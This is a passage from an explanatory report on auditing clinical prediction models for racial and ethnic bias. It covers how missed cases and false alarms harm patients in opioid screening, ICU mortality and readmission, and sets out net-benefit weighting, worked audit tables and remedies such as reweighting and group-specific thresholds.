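| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that change when Black patients' notes are relabelled "White" | 0 of 1,000 | 50 of 1,000 |
| White patients: injuries found | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Black patients: injuries found | 50 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
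| White patients: false alarms | 45 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
| Black patients: false alarms | 25 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
| FNR, White / Black | 0.20 / 0.50 | 0.20 / 0.20 |
| FPR, White / Black | 0.05 / 0.03 | 0.05 / 0.05 |

Model A passes the test perfectly but misses half of the injuries among Black patients. Model B has the same error rates in both groups, but it fails the test because relabelling Black patients as White removes the 10 points, and 50 patients lose their flags. If a developer removed the adjustment to make Model B pass, it would become Model A and miss 30 more injured Black patients.

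*EQUITRIAGE* (2026) found a similar effect for gender. It changed the patient's gender in 9,346 emergency cases based on MIMIC-IV records and asked five language models how urgent each case was. Young and Matthews report that 9.9% to 43.8% of the answers changed, depending on the model. The ratings showed directional gender bias even though they were calibrated, which means that they matched actual hospital admissions within each gender but does not guarantee equal error rates. The equivalent test for race is still only planned.

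## What missed cases and false alarms mean for patients

The harm from a missed case or a false alarm depends on what staff do when the model flags a patient. Patients the model misses lose out if a flag leads to an offer of treatment, while patients it wrongly flags lose out if a flag leads a doctor to withhold painkillers. A higher false negative rate could therefore disadvantage an ethnic group when flagged patients are offered treatment, but spare some of its members harm when flagged patients are denied painkillers.

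### From rates to patients

Suppose that 10,000 Black patients and 10,000 White patients are screened and that 3% of each group misuse opioids, which gives 300 cases and 9,700 other patients per group. A classifier with the false negative rates (FNRs) from the opioid audit, 0.32 for Black patients and 0.17 for White patients, would miss 96 cases among Black patients and 51 among White patients. The FNR gap of 15 percentage points therefore means 45 extra missed cases, while a gap of just one point in the false positive rate (FPR) would mean 97 extra false alarms.

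The balance shifts with the base rate. The table gives the effect of the same two gaps on 10,000 patients.

| Base rate | Extra missed cases (FNR gap of 0.15) | Extra false alarms (FPR gap of 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1%, as for opioid misuse at Rush | 17 | 99 |
| 3% | 45 | 97 |
| 13%, as for deaths in intensive care | 195 | 87 |

### Opioid-misuse screening

When a flag leads to treatment, a patient the model misses can lose a serious benefit. Medication for opioid use disorder lowers mortality, but few patients receive it, according to *Outcomes of a Hospitalist-Led Consult Service for Patients with Opioid Use Disorder* (2025). The Black patients the audited classifier missed also had a higher risk of death than those it found.

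A flag helps only if staff act on it. *Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of an EHR-Embedded AI Screener for Identifying Hospitalized Adults* studied a Wisconsin hospital where the screener flagged 157 hospital stays, 34 of which led to an addiction consult through the alert. At that rate, missing 45 more patients would mean about ten fewer consults. Staff dismissed 3,789 of the 4,328 alerts without recording a reason. The fall in readmissions at this hospital applied only to patients who had a consult. Among all hospitalized adults, the odds of readmission did not change (odds ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.94–1.07). Most of these adults had no opioid problem, so this figure could hide a benefit to the few who did.

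A false alarm in this setting may mean little more for the patient than an unnecessary conversation. Some apparent false alarms are real cases. At Rush, the classifier flagged 1,081 patients who had not reported misuse in the questionnaire. A reviewer who read their charts judged misuse at least probable in 533 of them, according to *External validation of an opioid misuse machine learning classifier*.

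False alarms do more damage when staff use a score to decide who may have opioids than when they use it to choose patients for review. *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms* (McElfresh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compares two US systems. NarxCare, a commercial product, uses prescription records to score a patient's risk of accidental overdose death from 0 to 999. A pharmacist who sees a misleadingly high score may refuse to fill a prescription and leave the patient in disabling pain. The Veterans Health Administration uses its own system, STORM, to choose patients for a case review and to show staff ways to reduce each patient's risk. A false alarm from STORM mainly takes up staff time. STORM's developers found that it predicted less well for non-white veterans. McElfresh and colleagues found no public analysis of NarxCare by patient group.

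Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026) write in *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring* that reports of patients being refused pain treatment because of NarxCare scores are increasing, particularly in marginalized communities. They rebuilt the model from its published description and got a PPV of 0.01 to 0.32, compared with the company's figure of 0.75. Their data and outcomes differed from the company's, so the result does not prove that NarxCare itself is this imprecise. *Opioid‐related policy changes* describes patients with chronic pain who feel that staff label them as addicts, and cites research in which stigma led people to avoid medical help. These accounts are good evidence that the harm occurs, but they do not show how often a false alarm causes it or whether it happens more in one ethnic group.

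The patients most exposed to this harm may also be the ones a text model is most likely to flag wrongly. In the Sydney discharge summaries, Goodman-Meza and colleagues found 27 false positives for prescription opioids in patients who were taking the drugs for pain. A hospital that restricted opioids in response to such flags would withhold them from people who medically need them.

### Deaths in intensive care

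The harms of errors in predicting death are easier to infer from how doctors might use the score than to measure. If doctors use the score to decide whom to examine more often or treat more intensively, a missed case could delay that care. The delay may be short, since intensive-care staff already watch their patients closely.

If clinicians discuss limiting care when a patient's score is high, a false alarm is probably the more dangerous error, because the family of a patient who would have survived might agree to less treatment. In the MIMIC-IV audit of deaths described earlier, the false positive rate was 0.28 for the "Other" group and 0.21 for White patients. At the death rates in that audit, the model would wrongly flag about 232 survivors per 1,000 patients in the "Other" group and 189 per 1,000 White patients. If every flag led to such a discussion, about 43 more survivors per 1,000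 patients would be affected in the "Other" group than among White patients.

An audit could also count this harm as a success. If a patient receives less treatment because of a false alarm and then dies, the flag counts as a true positive. Past decisions to limit care can affect the model too. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which the rate of "do not resuscitate" orders differed between African American and White patients. Staff record these orders in the notes, so a model can learn to associate them with approaching death.

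### Psychiatric readmission

When a model predicts a high risk of psychiatric readmission, a hospital could schedule an early appointment or keep the patient longer. If it uses the model to schedule early appointments, the patients the model misses lose follow-up that might have helped them. If it uses the model to extend stays, a false alarm can deprive a patient of days of freedom. These harms, too, are inferred from possible uses of the model.

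The extra text about psychosis in the notes of Black, Hispanic and Asian patients might cause more false alarms for them. If it did, they would receive more unneeded appointments under a policy that offers appointments to flagged patients, and more unnecessary restriction under a policy that restricts flagged patients. The 2019 psychiatric audit measured only the overall error rate, which gives a lost appointment the same weight as an unnecessary week in hospital.

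### Scarce follow-up

When a clinic can follow up only a fixed number of patients, a false alarm uses a place that another patient could have had. *Predictive Analytics for Retention in Care in an Urban HIV Clinic* describes a model that predicts which patients will drop out of care. Its developers judged it by the positive predictive value (PPV) among the 10% of patients with the highest scores. When they checked the model for bias, they focused on false negatives because missing a patient at risk is "presumably more harmful".

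When a clinic can call only a fixed number of patients, false alarms in one group can cause missed cases in another. Suppose a clinic can call 100 patients, and misleading notes put 20 patients from group A on the list who would have stayed in care anyway. They displace 20 patients from group B, six of whom then drop out. Group B now has six more missed cases although its scores have not changed, so an auditor who checked only group B's notes would not find the cause.

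### Weighing the two errors with net benefit

Net benefit combines both errors in one number:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

Here TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, n is the number of patients, and t is the risk at which acting becomes worthwhile. t equals c_FP ÷ (c_FP + c_FN), the best threshold from the argument for a single threshold, so one false alarm does t/(1 − t) times as much harm as one missed case.

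Suppose a hospital could recalibrate its opioid classifier to find the 45 extra missed cases among Black patients, but this would cause 97 more false alarms. The table shows how the trade-off depends on t.

| t | False alarms that weigh as much as one missed case | Weight of 97 false alarms, in missed cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 | 5 |
| 0.10 | 9 | 11 |
| 0.20 | 4 | 24 |
| 0.32 | 2.1 | 46 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 97 |

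At a t of 0.10, recalibration is clearly worthwhile, because the hospital would find 45 more cases and the added false alarms would count as much as 11 cases. When t is above about 0.32, the false alarms outweigh the cases found. A t of 0.10 might suit a decision to offer a consult, but a doctor who intended to stop a patient's painkillers should require a much higher risk.

Small differences in specificity can matter a lot on this scale. *Computable Structured Phenotype Versus Large Language Model Identification of Opioid Use Disorder* compared a language model with a set of rules for structured records. The rules had a sensitivity of 0.84 and a specificity of 0.964, while the language model had a sensitivity of 0.81 and a specificity of 0.996. At the estimated base rate of 5.6%, the language model would miss about 17 more cases per 10,000 visits but raise about 302 fewer false alarms. At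 a t of 0.10, those 302 false alarms weigh as much as 34 missed cases, so the language model is the better choice.

The formula implies that net benefit is above zero only if the PPV is higher than t. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) bases its guide to net benefit on the PPV. Comparing the PPV with t is a quick test of whether a score is useful. Filter's *Primary Care “Opioid Risk Scores” Poorly Predict Individual OD Risk* reports that the software company Epic designed its opioid score so that about one in ten flagged patients would have an overdose or a diagnosis of opioid use disorder. Even if the score works as designed, it helps only where staff would act at a risk below 10%. In its first external test, it flagged 185 of the more than 2,000 patients who went on to have one of these outcomes.

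### The argument over which error matters more

Zhang and colleagues prioritize gaps in recall (1 − FNR) because they expect hospitals to use models mostly for diagnosis, where they consider a false alarm better than a missed case. They also point out that a model that never flags anyone has no gap in specificity (1 − FPR), so equal FPRs alone are weak evidence that a model is fair.

Their first reason is sound when a flag leads to a harmless further check. Their second reason applies equally to recall, since a model that flags everyone has no gap in recall between ethnic groups. That reason supports measuring both errors but gives little support for ranking one above the other.

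The main objection concerns uses in which flagged patients can be punished or stigmatized. Nicole Fitzgerald, a drug researcher at Columbia University, told Filter that patients whom a risk score wrongly flags could be stigmatized or denied pain treatment. *Automated opioid risk scores* argues that such scores can also wrong patients as sources of knowledge, an ethical harm called epistemic injustice. A patient's account of pain may count for less than a proprietary score that outsiders cannot check.

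In such uses, the share of flagged patients who were flagged wrongly also matters. With the SMART-AI screener, this share was higher for Black patients than for White patients, despite similar false negative and false positive rates. If a hospital used the screener to restrict opioids, then among the patients restricted, a larger share of Black patients than of White patients would have no substance misuse.

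In *From Biomedical Datasets to Fairness-Aware Recommendations*, Alberola, Copado and colleagues (2026) report gaps in false negative and false positive rates separately, because a missed case may delay treatment while a false alarm may cause anxiety and unnecessary tests. They don't rank either error as worse in general. Reporting the gaps separately is the safer approach for a model that several departments might use in different ways.

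### Net benefit in different patient groups

The usual formula is a poor basis for comparing ethnic groups. If a hospital flags nobody, net benefit is zero in every group, even though more people fall ill in some groups than in others. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, therefore proposed

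subgroup net benefit = 1 − p + λ × net benefit

where p is the group's base rate and λ is the share of cases that treatment prevents. A group scores 1 if the disease places no burden on it.

The analysis used data from 477,558 people in UK Biobank, a research database, and models that predicted type 2 diabetes within five years from structured data. It set t at 15% and λ at 0.58, the reported effect of a lifestyle programme. The table gives the net benefit per 10,000 people in each subgroup.

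| Group | Nobody flagged | With the model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 | 55 |
| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 | 25 |
| Other | 9,679 | 9,690 | 11 |
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 | 7 |

The version of the model that used ethnicity as an input helped every group and narrowed the difference between White and Asian people by 48 units of benefit (95% interval 32–66). A version without ethnicity underestimated Asian people's risk and gave them 32 fewer units of benefit (16–49), which was more than half of their gain. Flagging a random 5% of people also narrowed the difference, by 25 units, but by making both groups worse off.

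Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues also examined scarce capacity, using a model for lung cancer screening and comparing areas by deprivation instead of ethnicity. When only 3% of people could have a scan, the choice of thresholds for the most deprived fifth and for everyone else changed the overall benefit by at most 0.8 units per 10,000, but changed the benefit to the most deprived fifth by 4.2. Giving priority to a disadvantaged group can therefore reduce the overall benefit only slightly.

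Which group benefits most can depend on the threshold t. *Quantifying the utility of type 2 diabetes polygenic risk score* measured the effect of adding genetic information to a diabetes model, using standardized net benefit, which is net benefit divided by the base rate. At a t of 0.10, the improvement was 1.6% for African American participants and 6.2% for European American participants. At a t of 0.30, the improvements were 15.7% and 5.4%, respectively. Averaged over all thresholds, there was little sign of a difference between the groups.

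Two other recent studies do not compare net benefit between ethnic groups. In *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility*, Naderalvojoud, Curtin and colleagues (2025) tested a model of prolonged opioid use after surgery on 397,150 veterans. Their main results compare clinical groups. The model became useful at a t of about 0.2 for patients in general, but only at about 0.5 for those who had taken opioids before surgery. Much of this difference probably comes from base rates, because flagging everyone has a positive net benefit until t reaches the base rate. *Evaluation of machine learning models for early prediction of gestational diabetes* reports an AUC of 0.84 for Caucasian women and 0.76 for Asian women, but calculates net benefit by pregnancy history rather than ethnicity. Readers cannot work out from the AUC difference alone how many Asian women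 would miss out on care.

A single net benefit for all patients can also hide a loss in one group. Suppose a new version of a classifier finds 30 more cases among White patients and 20 fewer among Black patients, with equal group sizes and no change in false alarms. Overall net benefit rises, but if catching a case is worth more than 1.5 times as much in the Black group as in the White group, patients as a whole are worse off. *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this critical ratio the K-value and suggests comparing it with treatment effects from clinical trials. In the paper's example, a heart-risk score had a K-value of 2.16 for men relative to women. Cholesterol-lowering treatment was about 1.87 times as effective in men, which is below the K-value, so the overall result still favoured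 the score.

In opioid screening, it also matters whether treatment can lower the high risk of death among the Black patients whom the classifier missed. If it can, finding one of these patients may do more good than finding an average case.

### Who should set the weights

Choosing the threshold t means deciding how many needless interventions are acceptable for each case found, which data on model accuracy cannot determine. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) describes t as the point at which a clinician or patient would choose to intervene. In practice, the developer often chooses it. Epic built its tolerance for false alarms into its score, and Zhang and colleagues chose thresholds by F1, which does not account for what happens to patients after they are flagged.

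Zhang and colleagues are unsure whether it is ethical to improve a model's performance for one group if doing so worsens it for another, and would leave that decision to healthcare providers case by case. Zhu and colleagues want people who use drugs to help decide how hospitals use such models and what safeguards they need. They cite a review in which fewer than 0.2% of studies of AI in healthcare reported any community involvement.

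Providers know what a flag will trigger, but patients bear the consequences of either error. For an opioid screener, people with untreated addiction bear most of the harm from missed cases, and people with chronic pain bear much of the harm from false alarms. A hospital that consulted only one of these groups would probably get a one-sided view of these harms. Hospitals should also ask Black and White patients separately, because a history of being disbelieved or refused treatment could make a false alarm more harmful to one group.

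### Comparison with care without the model

Doctors also miss cases and raise false alarms, so the harm from a model's errors depends on what would happen without it. In the example with 300 cases per group, suppose staff working without a model miss 180 Black patients and 150 White patients. A classifier that replaced their judgement would miss 96 Black patients and 51 White patients. Both groups would be much better off, although the gap between them would grow from 30 patients to 45. Rejecting the classifier because of this gap would leave 84 more Black patients without treatment.

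But if staff alone missed only 80 of the Black patients, replacing their judgement with the classifier would harm that group even if it helped patients on average. Existing care may well be unequal, since *Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of an EHR-Embedded AI Screener for Identifying Hospitalized Adults* notes that detection of opioid use disorder varies between demographic groups.

Some researchers have compared doctors' errors with a model's. In *Predicting opioid consumption after surgical discharge*, doctors prescribed opioids to 10.8% of the patients who took none after discharge, while a model would have recommended them for 6.7%. A similar comparison of missed cases would be biased against the model, because patients rarely take an opioid that nobody has prescribed. The published rates are for all patients together, so they don't show whether the model would reduce unnecessary prescriptions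 equally in each ethnic group.

Most screeners add to existing care instead of replacing it, so a patient the model misses may still get help. In Wisconsin, only 34 of the 267 addiction consults after the screener was introduced came directly through an alert. The share of hospitalized adults who received a consult went from 1.35% to 1.51%, and the share who received medication for opioid use disorder went from 0.76% to 0.71%. Neither change was statistically significant after adjustment for race, ethnicity and other factors. This adjustment accounts for changes in the mix of patients, but it cannot show whether Black and White patients benefited equally.

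## How to carry out a subgroup audit and respond to a gap

A hospital that uses a prediction model usually holds the records it needs to compare error rates between ethnic groups. Few published studies make that comparison, and surveys suggest that hospitals check their models for bias less often than for accuracy.

### How common audits are

*Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Rountree, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examined 45 highly cited papers on models that predict cardiovascular disease or severe COVID-19. Some papers compared AUCs between groups, but none used a fairness measure such as the gap in false negative rates. *Machine Learning and Public Health* (2025) found that none of 35 studies assessed unequal errors. *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity* cites a review in which only 5 of 84 studies of decision support in surgery included any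 analysis of equity.

*Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models* (Huang, Galal and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 12 studies that had tested clinical models for racial bias, including three on models that read notes. Eight of the 12 concluded that bias was present. Nine used a single measure, so they could easily have missed a gap of another kind. The review is not a reliable guide to how common bias is, because researchers may be less likely to publish a study that finds none.

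*A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) is a larger review. It covers 467 studies, more than half of which considered race or ethnicity. Of the 435 that compared groups, 346 compared performance measures such as sensitivity, but only 14 looked at calibration. Few of the studies used text. Among the most used public datasets, only MIMIC supplied clinical text, and only six papers used it for that purpose.

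Hospitals report checking their models more often than the literature suggests. In a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals described by the University of Minnesota, 61% had evaluated their predictive models for accuracy and 44% for bias. Healthcare Dive reports that in 2024, 82% of hospitals that used predictive AI had evaluated it for accuracy and 74% for bias. The two surveys may have counted different hospitals, so part of the increase may not be real. ASTP (2025), the US government's health-IT office, adds that fewer hospitals made these checks for all or most of their models. It is unclear from these figures what each hospital counted as a check for bias.

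### What to decide before seeing the results

Suppose a hospital wants to audit a model that reads discharge summaries and nursing notes and predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days. It has last year's records for 10,500 patients whom the developer did not use for training, with one discharge per patient. Before anyone calculates an error rate, the hospital writes down four decisions:

1. **Use and threshold.** A nurse will phone every flagged patient within two days and arrange an early appointment. The model flags patients with a predicted risk of at least 20%.
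2. **Groups.** The audit compares Black, Hispanic and Asian patients, and patients of unknown ethnicity, with White patients.
3. **Primary measure.** The main result is the gap in the false negative rate (FNR). The false positive rate (FPR) is secondary.
4. **Tolerable gap.** The hospital will accept a gap of up to 0.10, or ten more missed patients for every 100 who return.

Roy and colleagues also choose the false negative rate (FNR) for readmission, because a missed patient goes home without support while a false alarm mainly uses up staff time. For sepsis alerts, they compare FNRs at a fixed alarm rate, since staff start to ignore a system that raises too many alarms. When doctors read a predicted risk of death as a number, they prioritize calibration.

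Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026), in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, also set a tolerable gap in advance, at 5 percentage points. They used 7,166 cases to audit their own company's software, which helps review requests for insurers to approve treatment. The measured differences between racial and ethnic groups were small, but the intervals around them were so wide that Selvaraj and colleagues called the result inconclusive.

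The hospital also counts the readmissions in each group, because these limit what the audit can find.

| Group | Patients | Readmitted | Smallest detectable FNR gap with White patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 6,000 | 900 | – |
| Black | 2,000 | 360 | 0.09 |
| Hispanic | 1,500 | 210 | 0.11 |
| Asian | 500 | 60 | 0.18 |
| Unknown | 500 | 80 | 0.16 |

The last column assumes an FNR of about 0.40 and 80% power. For Asian patients, the audit could easily miss a gap well above the tolerable 0.10. The hospital can add earlier years of data or accept in advance that this comparison may be inconclusive.

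### Checking the labels and splitting the data

The hospital's records include only readmissions to the same hospital. If Hispanic patients more often go elsewhere, more of their readmissions will be missing from the labels. Two clinicians therefore review a random sample of charts from each group, including records from other hospitals where they can get them. They do not see the model's score, the recorded label or the ethnicity field, although they may still infer a patient's ethnicity from the notes.

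Most of the sample should come from patients without a recorded readmission, because a small error rate among them can add up to many cases. Suppose the reviewers find 3 missed readmissions among 100 Hispanic patients whom the hospital recorded as not readmitted. The 95% interval for that rate is about 1% to 8%, or between 13 and 109 missed readmissions across all 1,290 such patients, compared with 210 recorded ones. A sample of 100 can be enough to detect a problem but is too small to correct the FNR. The reviewers should also sample flagged and unflagged patients separately, since the effect on the FNR depends on which of them are mislabeled.

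No patient should appear in both the training and the test data. Otherwise, the model may rely on details of a patient's history from the training data, and the test will overstate its performance. Guellil, Andres and colleagues (2026), in *Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries*, could not prevent this because they could not tell which of their 2,040 summaries from 200 patients in Scotland belonged to the same person. They split the data by document instead. If each patient had ten summaries and a random fifth of all summaries were held out for testing, about nine in ten patients would have summaries in both sets.

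The organizations that controlled the Scottish data also refused to let the researchers link documents to patients' demographic details, because the link might identify someone. Guellil and colleagues therefore could not compare errors between ethnic groups. A hospital that audits its own model inside its own systems is in a better position to make this link, but it should get permission before it plans the rest of the audit.

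### The finished results

The first table gives the counts and error rates, with 95% Wilson intervals.

| Group | TP | FN | FP | TN | FNR | FPR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 540 | 360 | 1,020 | 4,080 | 0.40 (0.37–0.43) | 0.20 (0.19–0.21) | 0.35 |
| Black | 223 | 137 | 377 | 1,263 | 0.38 (0.33–0.43) | 0.23 (0.21–0.25) | 0.37 |
| Hispanic | 94 | 116 | 194 | 1,096 | 0.55 (0.48–0.62) | 0.15 (0.13–0.17) | 0.33 |
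| Asian | 33 | 27 | 79 | 361 | 0.45 (0.33–0.58) | 0.18 (0.15–0.22) | 0.29 |
| Unknown | 52 | 28 | 105 | 315 | 0.35 (0.25–0.46) | 0.25 (0.21–0.29) | 0.33 |

The second table compares each group with White patients. A positive gap means the model misses a larger share of readmissions in that group than among White patients.

| Group | FNR gap (95% interval) | Finding | AUC | Average predicted risk | Actually readmitted |
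|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | – | – | 0.78 | 15% | 15% |
| Black | −0.02 (−0.08 to 0.04) | Within the margin | 0.77 | 18% | 18% |
| Hispanic | +0.15 (0.08 to 0.23) | Gap | 0.74 | 11% | 14% |
| Asian | +0.05 (−0.07 to 0.18) | Inconclusive | 0.77 | 11% | 12% |
| Unknown | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | Inconclusive | 0.77 | 17% | 16% |

The gap for Hispanic patients is very unlikely to be chance. Its p-value is below 0.0001, which would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for all eight comparisons (four groups and two error rates). The hospital can't be sure that the gap exceeds the tolerable 0.10, because the interval starts at 0.08, but the best estimate is well above 0.10. The result for Asian patients is compatible with either no gap or a larger gap than the one for Hispanic patients, so the hospital should report it as inconclusive.

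### Finding the cause

The base rate is nearly the same for Hispanic and White patients, so it does not explain the gap. Hispanic patients have a higher FNR and a lower FPR, which suggests that the model gives them lower scores overall. It also underestimates their risk, predicting that 11% will return when 14% do. Their AUC is also a little lower, so their notes may contain less useful information.

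The hospital next breaks the errors down by note length, note type and preferred language. Guellil and colleagues plan similar checks if they get permission to link their data, and add deprivation and care-home residence. In the example, language matters most:

| Hispanic patients by preferred language | Patients | Readmitted | Missed | FNR | Median words in notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 900 | 120 | 52 | 0.43 | 520 |
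| Spanish | 600 | 90 | 64 | 0.71 | 310 |

The false negative rate for English speakers is close to the rate for White patients. Most of the gap comes from Spanish speakers, whose notes are much shorter.

A clinician then reads the notes of patients the model missed in several groups. The notes on Spanish speakers rarely record whether the patient has help at home or has had trouble taking medicines, because staff often took the history without an interpreter. The model gives higher scores when notes mention such problems, so these Spanish speakers get low scores. Because the hospital found this pattern by searching through the results, it should check the pattern on the next year's patients before relying on it.

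Software can help with this search but should not replace the reading. Roy and colleagues tested a program designed to identify whether a gap comes from the model's use of misleading variables or from faulty labels. In simulated data with one cause at a time, it was right in all 144 cases. When they gave it the wrong variables to examine, it missed the true cause in all 48 runs, reported no material gap in 36 of them, and gave no warning that the variables were wrong.

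### After deployment

An audit covers the model and the notes at one point in time, and hospitals are changing how they write notes. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 73% of US hospitals used AI to document conversations with patients in 2025, and 34% used it to generate discharge summaries. A model trained on notes written by people may make different errors on AI-generated text. A hospital should therefore repeat the audit when its notes change or the developer updates the model.

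Between audits, a running total can give an earlier warning. Roy and colleagues calculated the gap for each batch of 1,200 simulated patients and updated the total with the formula

new total = max(0, old total + gap − usual gap − 0.005)

An alarm goes off when the total reaches a limit. Suppose the usual gap is 0.05, the new gap is 0.10 and the limit is 0.15. Each batch then adds 0.045 to the total, so the alarm goes off at the fourth batch. At a middle setting, the method detected 40 of 48 simulated changes but also raised 27 false alarms. All 27 came from one of the three simulated populations, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. A limit that works well at one hospital may therefore work badly at another.

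Quarterly monitoring would be difficult at the example hospital. With about 52 Hispanic readmissions per quarter, chance alone could move the FNR for Hispanic patients by 0.13 in either direction. A yearly audit would detect changes later but would be much easier to interpret.

After deployment, an effective intervention can also make the model look worse. Suppose the nurses' calls prevent a fifth of the readmissions among flagged patients. The 540 true positives among White patients fall to 432, and the model's measured FNR rises from 0.40 to 0.45, although its predictions have not changed. Among Hispanic patients, the FNR rises from 0.55 to 0.61. To avoid this problem, a hospital can run a new version for a few months without showing its flags to staff, and measure its errors during that period.

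### Missing ethnicity, merged categories and intersections

Patients of unknown ethnicity should have their own row, because leaving them out could hide a gap. The hospital can also calculate how much these patients could change the result. At one extreme, if all 52 flagged readmissions in the unknown group were of Hispanic patients and all 28 missed ones were of White patients, the gap between Hispanic and White patients would shrink from 0.15 to 0.02. At the opposite extreme, it would grow to 0.23. The measured gap therefore disfavours Hispanic patients whatever the unknown patients' ethnicity. For Asian patients, the same calculation gives a range of −0.18 to 0.25, so the gap could be in either direction. These ranges do not account for chance variation.

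Guessing ethnicity from names, as in the Canadian tumour audit, fills gaps in the records with uncertain data. The hospital should first compare the guesses with self-reported ethnicity in a sample from each group, and keep results based on guessed ethnicity in a separate table. Asking patients again at their next visit is slower but gives better data.

Missing ethnicity data may matter less when choosing a remedy. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, used US census data to simulate audits that recommend one of five methods. Hiding some or all of the race and sex labels from the methods changed the recommendation in 37% of comparisons. Repeating an audit with complete labels but a new random seed and sample changed it in 54%. However, Tomar still used the complete labels to measure errors, so the result does not apply to a hospital without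 them at that stage.

Merged categories produce results that are hard to act on. *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* describes a study by Lucas and colleagues of four models that predicted readmission after colorectal cancer surgery in 112,077 patients. The models met the 80% rule for Black patients and failed it only for patients of "Other" race, who made up less than 6% of the total. This group may have included people whose race the hospital had recorded wrongly. A hospital could not tell from this result whose care to change. It should keep detailed categories in the data, merge them only for the analysis, and publish the categories in each merged group.

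Groups defined by more than one trait, such as older Black women, quickly become too small to test. When Roy and colleagues combined race with insurance type, the smallest group had an average of three cases. By their formula, the smallest gap they could detect was 1.02, but error rates cannot differ by more than 1. An auditor can choose a few important combinations in advance, set a minimum number of cases for testing, and publish only the counts for groups below that minimum, if this would not identify anyone.

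### Better labels, more data and retraining

The best response depends on the cause of the gap. If the labels are faulty, the hospital needs better ones. Huang and colleagues describe an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help. It predicted healthcare costs, which were a poor measure of need, so Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. Predicting measures of health instead of costs made the results for the two groups more similar.

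In the readmission example, the labels are sound but the notes lack information. The hospital could use interpreters when taking histories and add structured questions about help at home. These changes would take months to affect the model, but they would also give staff better notes.

If a group has too few patients in the training data, developers sometimes give its records more weight, duplicate them or generate synthetic ones. Kumar and Rose (2026), in *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness*, tested these methods on models that predict death in hospital among patients with heart failure. They trained the models on structured data from MIMIC-IV or from Stanford and tested them on 37,008 later hospital stays at Stanford. No method consistently raised the AUC within ethnic groups. Some methods raised recall by up to 15 percentage points in some groups,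 but the improvement depended on the type of model and the threshold.

Their results also show the danger of a badly chosen threshold. Before augmentation, the Stanford models identified fewer than 5% of deaths in every group. Kumar and Rose had chosen thresholds to maximize accuracy, and because only about 5% of patients died, a model could be highly accurate while flagging almost nobody.

Reweighting worked better in a study of postpartum depression reviewed by Huang and colleagues, where it reduced the gap in sensitivity between Black and White women from 0.19 to 0.02. Removing race from the inputs reduced the gap to 0.05. Methods that build a fairness goal into training did worse in both of the reviewed studies that tried them, and adversarial debiasing also gave disappointing results in the audit of 57 tasks.

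All eight studies in the review that tried to reduce bias reported success, but the researchers chose the measures of success themselves. A hospital that changes its model should test it on new patients, using the same measure as in its original audit.

### Changing the words or changing the output

Chen, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Text Specific and Blackbox Fairness Algorithms in Multimodal Clinical NLP*, compared two remedies, one that works on the text and one that works on any model's output. They predicted death in hospital and 25 medical conditions from MIMIC-III, using a neural network for the notes, another for measurements such as blood pressure, and a logistic regression that combined the two.

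The first remedy changes the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. The researchers chose words related to race and used them to find the directions in which the embeddings differ by race. If *b*₁ to *b*ₙ are these directions and *w* is a word's embedding, the part of *w* that relates to race is

w_B = (w·b₁)b₁ + … + (w·bₙ)bₙ

The method subtracts the part of a word's vector that lies along the racial directions and rescales the rest to length 1. For example, if the vector is (0.6, 0.8) and the only racial direction is (1, 0), subtracting that part leaves (0, 0.8), which is rescaled to (0, 1).

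The second remedy, equalized-odds post-processing, leaves the model unchanged and sets separate thresholds for each group to give every group the same FNR and FPR. The thresholds can be partly random, so two patients in the same group with the same score may get different decisions.

Post-processing generally reduced the gaps more than changing the embeddings did, but it lowered the AUC. Changing the embeddings raised the AUC in some tasks. The evidence for ethnic groups is limited, as the test set for deaths contained only 60 Asian patients, about eight of whom would have died at the average death rate. The embedding method applies only to models that give each word one fixed list of numbers, so a BERT-type model would need a different version.

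### Group-specific thresholds

Separate thresholds are attractive because a hospital can set them without retraining the model, which matters when the hospital does not own the model. According to Richwine and colleagues, 74% of the hospitals that used predictive AI had models from their records vendor. Liu and colleagues found 31 studies that adjusted a model's output to reduce bias, and 19 of them set thresholds by group.

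Roy and colleagues compared group-specific thresholds with recalibration in simulated data on 16 diseases, with three runs per disease. They defined the groups by insurance, not ethnicity, and measured the gap as the larger of the between-group differences in sensitivity and FPR. Recalibration adjusted each group's scores to match its observed risk. For the threshold method, they chose a threshold for each group on one set of patients, keeping overall accuracy at or above 96% of its original level, and tested the thresholds on another set.

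| | Recalibration by group | Recalibration and thresholds by group |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the gap shrank | 19 of 48 | 48 of 48 |
| Average change in the gap | +0.009 | −0.285 |
| Runs in which calibration improved | 33 of 48 | 33 of 48 |

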